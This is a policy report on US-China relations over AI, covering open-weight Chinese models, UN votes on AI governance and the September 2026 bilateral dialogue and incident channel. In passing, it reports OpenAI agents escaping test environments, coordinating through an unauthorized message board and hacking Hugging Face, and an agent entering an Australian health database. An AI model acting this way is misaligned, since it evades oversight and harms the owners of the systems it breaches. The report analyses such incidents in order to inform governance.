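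EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were available to download by 22 October 2026. If Indonesia's health ministry downloaded the model to answer questions from rural clinics, its position could be compared with that of a member of a pooled project. Such a project would have to set terms for compute, know-how, weights, benefits and decision rights.

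The ministry has a complete copy of the weights, which neither Z.ai nor Beijing can take back. Forethought's design for a joint project would give a founding member only part of an encrypted file. The ministry's access is also more secure than access to a closed American model. After Washington's order in June, Anthropic switched off its newest models for all users because it could not check nationalities in real time. An equivalent order from Beijing would not have interrupted an Indonesian clinic running GLM-5.3 on a local server.

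The ministry also gets much of the benefit. Subject to the licence, it can adapt the model to Indonesian medical terms and keep any money it saves. It has no claim on Z.ai's income, though a partner with a share in the project might.

The ministry gets no compute. Z.ai still has the use of the chips that trained GLM-5.3, and the ministry would have to buy or rent its own hardware. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

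The ministry learns only a little of the know-how. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* cautions that openness can mean many things for an AI model, and that releasing the weights is only one of them. The weights do not come with the training data or a record of the failed experiments from which Z.ai's engineers learned what to avoid. Indonesian engineers could become good at adapting GLM-5.3 and still be unable to train its successor.

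The ministry also gets no say over the successor to GLM-5.3. Z.ai chooses what to train, which languages to favour, what safety tests to run and whether to publish. If the company kept its next model closed, or Chinese officials refused a licence, the ministry could keep using GLM-5.3, but that model would fall behind newer ones. Indonesia's membership of WAICO would not change this.

Open weights also can't be withdrawn if a model proves dangerous, whereas members of a pooled project could decide together to withdraw theirs. According to the House committee, users can strip the safeguards from an open model for a few thousand dollars in compute. A government may accept that risk if it cares mainly about independence from foreign suppliers, but it has less reason to if it cares mainly about loss of control, since an open release gives it a powerful model without any way to stop others from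 misusing the same one.

### How Washington has answered

The Trump administration also supports open weights. Its Action Plan of July 2025 says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan lets developers decide whether to publish their models and calls on the government to create a supportive environment for American open models. Washington's reasons for wanting other countries to build on American companies' models are therefore similar to Beijing's reasons for wanting them to build on Chinese ones. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

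The harshest American criticism came on 20 November 2026 from two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino. Their press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), presents the results of an investigation that began in April. The committees obtained information from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. These companies used Chinese open models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

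The chairs argue that China is using open weights to make other countries dependent on it. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a combination of "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They compare the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs also say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and copy their abilities, which would mean that some of what China shares was taken from American companies without their consent.

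The comparison with Huawei holds only in part. A carrier needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, but a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it for years even if the supplier raises prices or disappears. The company depends on the supplier only if it wants the next version. The chairs have a stronger argument when they say that open models are hard to trace, because companies can rename them and build them into other products.

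The chairs' security argument also has a gap. They cite public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is a serious example of misuse, but the chairs' main remedy is to build up cheap American open models, which criminals could also download. American models would address the fear of Chinese influence over how a model behaves, but not the danger of publishing powerful weights.

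The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These recommendations are not the administration's, although some of the evidence for them comes from federal agencies. According to the Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, the chairs urged the president to back low-cost American models.

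## How have the two governments spoken and voted at the United Nations?

In 2024 the United States and China each introduced a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, and each co-sponsored the other's. Two years later the United States was voting against the UN's work on AI, while China still called the UN the main channel for governing AI. They mostly disagree about where governments should discuss AI and who should lead the discussion. Neither has asked the Assembly to vote on a limit on frontier models.

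### The Assembly's record

The table covers texts on AI in general or on its civilian uses. It gives votes in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Date | Text | Sponsor | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | United States | No vote | Led | Co-sponsored |
| 1 July 2024 | International cooperation on AI capacity-building | China | No vote | Co-sponsored | Led |
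| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | All members, in talks led by Sweden and Zambia | No vote | Accepted | Accepted |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | President of the Assembly, after talks led by Spain and Costa Rica | No vote | Let it pass | Supported |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | Secretary-General's list | 117–2–2 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
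| 24 November 2026 | Draft on AI governance, in committee | Russia and four others | 79–57–47 | Against | Not in press reports |

"No vote" means only that no delegation asked for one. A government can dislike a text and still let it through.

The Assembly can give orders only to the UN itself. In resolution 79/325, it told the Secretary-General to find staff for the panel and the dialogue within existing resources, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The panel's experts write an annual report based on existing research and have no right to enter a laboratory or see a company's test results. The dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss safety, the needs of developing countries, the compatibility of national rules, and AI's social and economic effects.

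No text in the table requires a government to report a training run, test a model, warn another country of an incident or stay below a size limit. None sets up a common model or shared data centres. The nearest thing to sharing resources is Secretary-General António Guterres's August 2025 report to members on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building in developing countries.

The Security Council can bind states, but its meetings on AI have produced speeches and no binding rules. The United States and China can each veto its resolutions. A vote or speech at the UN therefore has few consequences for either government, and is better evidence of its attitude to the UN than of what it would accept in a treaty.

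### Each other's co-sponsors in 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, by consensus according to China News Service. American diplomats had written it around "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the phrase in the title of Biden's executive order. It says that developers should put people at the centre when they design and use AI systems. China was among its 123 co-sponsors, according to the Morning Star, a British newspaper.

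China's resolution followed on 1 July. It calls on richer countries to help poorer ones gain the skills and infrastructure to use AI, and it calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. That last phrase was aimed at least partly at export controls, but the United States co-sponsored the text.

Both governments could accept this because Washington got its language on safety and human rights, Beijing got its language on development, and neither text covered military AI. The American chip export controls stayed in force throughout.

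In the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 annex to the broader Pact for the Future, governments committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces both ideas to a UN advisory body, which wanted a panel like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation.

The tone in the Security Council was already less friendly. At its first formal meeting on AI, which Britain called in July 2023, speakers debated risks and rewards, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. China's ambassador backed a central role for the UN in setting principles. The American delegate warned governments against using AI to censor or repress people.

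The United States called another meeting during its Council presidency, on 19 December 2024. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that AI could help find new medicines but also make cyberattacks more destructive, and that repressive regimes were using it to track journalists, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied that AI was not a cake for a small group of people and that Beijing opposed "discriminatory barriers", according to Zhang (2024) in *China's envoy*. The two governments thus all but openly accused each other of repression and obstruction in the same year that each co-sponsored the other's resolution.

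### The weakened text of August 2025

Spain and Costa Rica then led months of talks on how the panel and dialogue would work. Governments disagreed mainly over whether the dialogue should lead to an agreed text. CADE, which follows digital diplomacy, reports that the third draft provided for an Assembly resolution on AI governance. The fourth replaced this with negotiations on a declaration of "common understandings". In the final version, governments dropped the declaration too, and the dialogue's results became material for a later review of the Global Digital Compact.

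The Assembly adopted that version without a vote on 26 August 2025, seven months after Trump took office and after his officials had refused to sign the Paris statement. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on an unrelated text about UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It could have done the same with the AI text but did not, which suggests that US officials thought the text was harmless after the cuts or not worth opposing.

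China spoke through the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating bloc. Iraq's delegate said on the group's behalf that it had shown "considerable flexibility" and still wanted stronger support for capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN remained relevant.

### A proposal on biological weapons

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an "AI verification system" that everyone could trust. He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. The convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The proposal fits poorly with the rest of Trump's policy, and it would have been a large change for the United States, which withdrew in 2001 from talks on adding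 inspections to the convention.

Little seems to have come of it. By December 2026 the administration had apparently produced neither a treaty text nor a working system.

The offer would have made AI a tool for inspectors without placing controls on AI companies, so it did not contradict what Kratsios told the Security Council the next day. But it shows that Trump did not object in principle to verifying an international ban, at least on weapons that the United States says it gave up decades ago.

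### 24 September 2025: Kratsios and Ma

South Korea held the Council's presidency that month, and its president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the meeting on AI and international security. Guterres asked for a binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, said that countries that don't trust each other need agreements they can verify, and that researchers were working on software and hardware for this. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Lee and Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, were among many speakers who wanted formal measures on military AI.

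Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". According to CSIS, he also described existential risk, the idea that AI could destroy humanity, as an "ideological fixation", and listed it with social equity and climate "catastrophism". Instead of common rules, he offered help building "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure, an offer he later repeated in New Delhi.

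CSIS points out that American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance when they refused to sign the Paris text. The speech therefore went from objecting to one text to rejecting global governance in general. CSIS also thinks the speech signalled doubt about voluntary agreements, but that reading is harder to reconcile with Washington's endorsement of a voluntary declaration in New Delhi the following February.

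Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu, speaking for China, said that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). CSIS quotes him attacking "high fences around a small yard", the Biden administration's own metaphor for its export controls. He wanted countries to develop norms and standards by international consensus.

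CSIS sees this as an attempt to weaken American leadership and gain soft power. That is probably right but incomplete, since Ma, like the 2023 Initiative, asked for consensus, which would give the United States a veto.

The UN launched the Global Dialogue the next day. In his speech, which his ministry published as *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025), Ma called the August resolution "a significant step forward". The US government stayed away, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

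### Washington begins to vote no

The United States took its new position to the General Assembly within weeks, first on military AI. It had voted for a resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024, but in 2025 it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a similar one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said the text risked leading to a regime of "centralized control over a critical technology", wording close to Kratsios's.

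The United States also opposed a draft on the risks of putting AI into the command systems of nuclear weapons. A committee passed that draft by 118 votes to 9, the United Nations reported. China did not vote against either text.

The US vote against the nuclear resolution is weak evidence of a retreat from the understanding that Biden and Xi reached in November 2024. France and Russia also voted no, so nuclear-armed states may have had their own objections to the wording, and a vote against a resolution does not withdraw a promise made to Beijing.

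In February 2026 the Assembly had only to approve the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts for the Scientific Panel, but the American delegate insisted on a recorded vote. The United States had let the Assembly create the panel and the dialogue six months earlier. The delegate now objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

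Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the panel. Ukraine and Tunisia abstained, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions. American allies such as Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined a European statement welcoming the panel.

China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The panel has gone beyond these subjects, publishing a brief in September 2026 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The brief described how a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

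The first full session of the dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Governments had dropped the idea of a negotiated declaration, so the session was to end with a summary by the co-chairs, and delegations could state their positions without having to accept anyone else's. China had been seeking support among developing countries before the session. In May, Fu told a group of governments interested in AI capacity-building that global governance "must keep pace with the times" (Fu 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*).

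### 23 September 2026: frontier AI reaches the Security Council

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). During his visit, Trump dismissed international oversight of AI as a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes this position as out of step even with Xi's.

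On 23 September France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened ministers to discuss frontier AI. New York University's Center on International Cooperation calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of control. France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's remit. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

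Four outside experts spoke before the governments did. The requests in the first four rows of this table come from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The last column shows which of the six degrees of international control each speaker's requests would reach at most.

| Speaker | What the speaker asked for | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|
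| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, and agreements that promote safer designs | Common standards |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common ways to measure capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for sharing threats | Common standards |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common tests, and ways to verify what states promise | Verified limits |
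| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents do, and more open-source AI | Common standards |
| Michael Kratsios, United States | Dialogue that does not turn into global governance | Dialogue |
| Fu Cong, China | Better emergency response, coordinated rules and standards, and a global framework | Common standards |

Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua, he added that fast progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. The first remark was slightly milder than his 2025 speech, because in it he accepted that governments may discuss AI, even in the Council. A few days later Trump agreed with Xi on a dialogue and an incident channel. The United States evidently objected to bodies in which every country has a say, but not to private talks with the one rival that builds comparable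 models.

According to Xinhua's Chinese-language summary, Fu began his reply by asserting every country's right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. He condemned exclusive "small circles" and pressure to take sides, warning that they would split technical standards and leave systems unable to work together. He also encouraged open source.

On safety, Fu then asked governments to keep improving their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address dangers that arise within AI systems and dangers that follow from their use. The first category could include loss of control, though the summary does not use that term. He wanted firm action against terrorists and criminal gangs that misuse AI, caution about its military uses, and final decisions left to people. He called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it should not become a game for rich countries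 and rich people. He also recommended WAICO, which he described as the first intergovernmental organization for AI.

The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) accurately describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework, but Fu did not say who would oversee what. In Xinhua's account, he proposed no inspections, mandatory tests for Chinese models or limits on training. A framework with broad consensus could include all of these or none. "Common wealth" refers to who should benefit, but Fu did not offer to share compute, training methods or closed weights.

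The Center on International Cooperation writes that the United States and China answered France "from opposite positions". They disagreed about the UN's role, but they were much closer to each other than to Amodei on what a frontier developer should have to do. Amodei, who runs one of the companies that such rules would bind, asked for verification. Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted people to stay in control of AI, but said that each state should decide how to ensure this, a position that both China and the United States could accept.

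The meeting also shows the Council's limits. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* records that four members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, had tried a smaller step on 31 December 2025 by issuing a joint statement on AI and international security. Neither the United States nor China joined them.

### The Russian draft of November 2026

The Assembly's Second Committee deals with economic and development questions, and all 193 members sit on it. In November 2026 Russia gave the committee a draft on AI governance co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The 13-paragraph draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI for development, supports the Scientific Panel and the dialogue, and asks for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life, none of which was new.

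The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, gives 42 abstentions. The higher figure is more likely because it brings the total to 183, and 183 or 184 countries voted on other texts before the committee. EconoTimes also dates the vote to 25 November, but Russian media reported the result before midnight on the 24th in New York.

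The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion had begun. Britain said the vote itself proved the lack of consensus. Canada spoke for Australia and New Zealand too, and objected mostly to the way the draft had been handled. Other votes against it came from Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay.

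Developing countries did not vote as a bloc. Cuba argued for the draft, and Mexico voted for it but asked for respect for the existing mandates of the panel and dialogue. Zambia, which has worked closely with China on AI capacity-building at the UN, abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue.

Neither EconoTimes nor the Russian reports give China's vote. China probably voted in favour, since the draft's themes are its own and it usually sides with developing countries on such texts. But it did not co-sponsor the draft, which weakly suggests that it did not want to lead the effort. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December 2026.

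### Why the consensus ended

The change of government in Washington accounts well for the votes on military AI and for the US decision in February 2026 to force a vote on a list of names that nearly every other country would have accepted without one.

The change goes beyond AI. In the same round of committee votes in November, the United States was one of three countries to oppose a text on international trade, and it refused to support one on sand and dust storms because the text mentioned meetings in Tehran. Twelve of the committee's 13 texts went to a recorded vote. Some of the American votes on AI are therefore about the UN and would probably have been the same on another subject.

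Fifty-seven countries voted against the Russian draft in November, and Washington's change of mind doesn't explain why. Most European governments opposed the draft even though it praised the panel and the dialogue, which they had supported. They objected over control of the process. In 2025, governments had avoided a dispute by postponing the question of whether UN talks on AI should end in an agreed text. The Europeans saw the Russian draft as an attempt to settle part of that question early and on Moscow's terms.

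Sponsorship also affected the vote. In 2024 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had each co-sponsored the other's resolution, which left other countries little reason to object. Russia, which was at war with Ukraine and had no leading AI company, could not offer the same reassurance. A Chinese draft with the same 13 paragraphs might have won more votes, though the United States would almost certainly not have voted for it.

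## What have Washington and Beijing agreed with each other?

Since November 2023, Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold talks on AI, to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent has described an understanding on military decisions in general, but China has not confirmed it in those terms. No written agreement between them limits what AI a company or state may build.

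### From Woodside to Geneva

When Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, they agreed that officials should hold talks on AI. Relations had been poor since an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that February, and the leaders mainly wanted to restore regular contact, including between their armed forces. The White House described the AI talks as a way to address the risks of advanced AI systems and make them safer. The Chinese readout listed a government dialogue on AI among several areas of cooperation, without confining it to safety.

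The difference mattered six months later, when delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and argued for the UN as the main channel for governance. Publicly, Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the two sides' ability to discuss the subject calmly at all as a meaningful step. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, is less generous and describes the results as "modest".

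The two delegations were also mismatched. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which manages relations with the United States, led the Chinese side. That arrangement suits an exchange of positions better than a discussion of how to test a model.

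When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the two sides agreed to arrange a second round of their AI dialogue, according to the Chinese readout in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. In the same talks, the Chinese side complained of "illegal unilateral sanctions". Biden had less than five months left in office, and the second round never took place.

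The Asia Society says that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department's envoy post survived the change of administration, mainly because of how the Americans had staffed the channel. A new president picks his own National Security Council staff, and with the envoy gone too, Washington had no official whose job was to arrange the next meeting. Staffing doesn't explain why the two sides failed to meet in the autumn of 2024, when those officials were still in their posts. Beijing may have preferred to wait for the result of the American election.

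### One sentence on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, the two leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this understanding, which is one sentence long. The leaders also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but they made no specific commitments on this.

The sentence was new mainly for China, which had not made such a statement before. The United States had already written in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep a person "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had made similar statements.

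The commitment to human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces can still use AI to detect missiles, choose targets or advise a leader on how to respond. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch because of it, neither government would have broken the commitment, because a human would still have made the decision. The two governments also did not agree on a way to check each other's command systems.

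Even so, the Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries when it wrote about their coming talks in 2026. Both governments gave up an option, though neither was known to want it.

### A gap of 28 months

Official talks on AI then stopped. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, and the Chinese readout listed AI among several promising fields for cooperation, but the meeting was mostly about trade and led to no AI talks.

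The two governments took up the subject again in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. On 19 May the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue. Guo called the countries "two leading AI powers" that needed to promote the technology and improve its governance together, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website.

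The idea survived in between, partly because scholars kept meeting. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman said the dialogue was based on mutual interest, without mutual trust. Edelman said the two governments do not trust each other on these issues, and their political relationship always affects such work, however well the scholars get on.

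### New York, 20 September 2026

In early September, two people briefed on the plans told Reuters that US and Chinese officials would discuss AI safety in the middle of the month, with Bessent leading the US side. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described these as the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office.

The AI talks were part of wider trade consultations in New York on Sunday 20 September, where Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's brief report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mostly covers trade and mentions at the end that the teams also discussed AI. Four days later, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said that He and Bessent, each as the lead person for his side, had held their first dialogue on AI "within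 the economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to China National Radio.

The two texts that followed both refer to the "next" exchange. Based on the Commerce Ministry's account, the first was in New York, at least by Beijing's count.

Responsibility for the AI talks had also moved within each government since Geneva. Security and technology officials had led for Washington then, and a Foreign Ministry department for Beijing. Now the lead on each side was the official who also negotiates tariffs. Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents, so the talks no longer depend on a mid-level official keeping a post. But the change also ties talks on dangerous AI systems to the state of the trade truce. If the truce broke down, the AI talks could easily lapse too. Either side might also be tempted to make a concession on AI safety in return for one on a trade issue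 such as soybeans.

### Two accounts of the state visit

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September and held talks with Trump at the White House on the morning of the 24th. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi said that both countries had strong AI capabilities and might compete, but could cooperate even more. He said they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He wanted the two countries to continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and work together to prevent misuse. He also said that people must keep AI under their control.

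The line about strengths is the friendliest statement either leader has made to the other about AI. A generous reading is that it could include shared research, but it could equally mean that the United States should stop restricting China's access to its chips. The Chinese readout includes no proposal alongside the line.

The results came out in two separate texts. Neither government published a joint statement on AI, so their wording has to be compared.

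| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
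| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

The table draws on Xinhua, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and the wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The passages are nearly identical apart from the names, and officials on the two sides had plainly worked from a common draft. They differ slightly on timing, as only the American wording would have allowed a meeting in October.

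The difference in vocabulary could matter more. The two terms cover the same systems for now, but an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could one day use the researchers' narrower meaning to argue that the model was not a super intelligence. China's choice of the broader, older term makes that argument harder for its own officials to make, at least on paper.

AI was one of many items, seventh on the Chinese list, after cooperation against narcotics and before the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though analysts valued the working groups that came out of it because they might keep disputes from escalating.

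According to Xinhua, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". That agreement does not mention AI, but an AI system breaking into a military network would concern both the memorandum and the new incident channel. The two governments have not said which line an official should use in that case.

Three days after the visit ended, Beijing described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The word "advancing" fits China's general position that AI talks are about development as well as danger.

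### What the incident channel is meant to do

Berkowitz reported that Bessent had focused on the channel in New York. Bessent gave the fullest public description of it in November. According to Sputnik, Washington and Beijing were building a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. EconoTimes adds that each government would report on its own side's models.

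The purpose is to keep either government from misreading the other's intentions. Suppose an American company's AI agent got into a Chinese power company's computers during a test. Chinese defenders would see an intrusion from American addresses and could reasonably conclude that the US government was preparing an attack. A quick message from Washington, saying that a company had lost control of a system and was shutting it down, might stop Beijing from retaliating.

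This has nearly happened to a third country. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health database in June 2026 during an internal exercise, and that the company found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age (November 2026). As an American ally, Australia had no reason to suspect an attack, but China would have had one.

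The same case raises most of the questions the two governments have left open. Berkowitz noted on the day of the announcement that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes found that the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents were reportable, or what either government should do after an alert.

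A fuller US-Chinese agreement could include rules on what to report, as the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war does. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement eight years after they set up their hotline.

| Question | US-Soviet agreement of 1971 | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war | A "serious" incident, in Bessent's words, with no definition |
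| How fast? | Immediately | Promptly, according to Bessent |
| By what route? | Mainly the hotline | A new line, with no published operator |
| What must the sender do next? | Try to make the weapon harmless | Nothing published |
| Is there notice in advance? | Yes, of missile launches towards the other's territory | Nothing published |

Nuclear weapons were an easier subject for the old agreement because governments owned all of them and usually knew where they were. Private companies run the American AI models, so the White House can pass on a warning only if a company has told it about the problem. Neither September text requires companies to report incidents to their own governments, so a government could learn of an accident too late to warn the other promptly.

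Open weights make reporting even harder. If criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American bank, Beijing may know less about the attack than Washington does. It is unclear whether Bessent meant to include such attacks among incidents involving China's models, and even if he did, Beijing could not shut the model down.

The theft of a frontier model's weights would be serious by almost any definition, but it would also be awkward to raise with Beijing. If Washington suspected a Chinese agency, a call could show that agency how much the investigators knew.

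If one government said its AI system had escaped, the other could not easily tell whether this was true, because a government might say the same thing to cover up a failed cyberattack. The other side would want evidence, such as records of what the system had done, but those records could reveal how the model works and where its defences are weak. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reports, but warns that distrust could hinder even that. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for an alert and a common understanding of the response, either side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

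A communication line also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defense secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined.

In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, published a possible agenda for November that addresses some of these gaps. It cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to make progress on specific issues at the next exchange. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposes that the two governments begin by defining a major risk and deciding which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report.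 It argues that without notifications there would be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop.

The commentary goes well beyond China's official texts. The account writes openly about models losing control and escaping, which Beijing's proposals at the UN cover in a phrase. A penalty for failing to report would be the first real obligation in the bilateral record. But Beijing is free to disown the piece because it is a commentary. Its last item, that other countries should have more say in AI discussions, is closer to the official line and would be much harder for the Trump administration to accept.

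### Bessent's "no illusions"

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private group in New York, that the dialogue had begun at Trump's direction, according to Sputnik. He gave the dialogue two purposes, The Straits Times reported: protecting both countries from dangers they have in common, and avoiding "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Bessent expected the two sides to compare their best practices for testing advanced models before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". That would be more useful than exchanging principles, because American testers could learn, for instance, how Chinese testers try to get a model to help with a cyberattack. It would not create a common standard, because each government would still decide for itself which methods to adopt and whether a failed test should stop a release.

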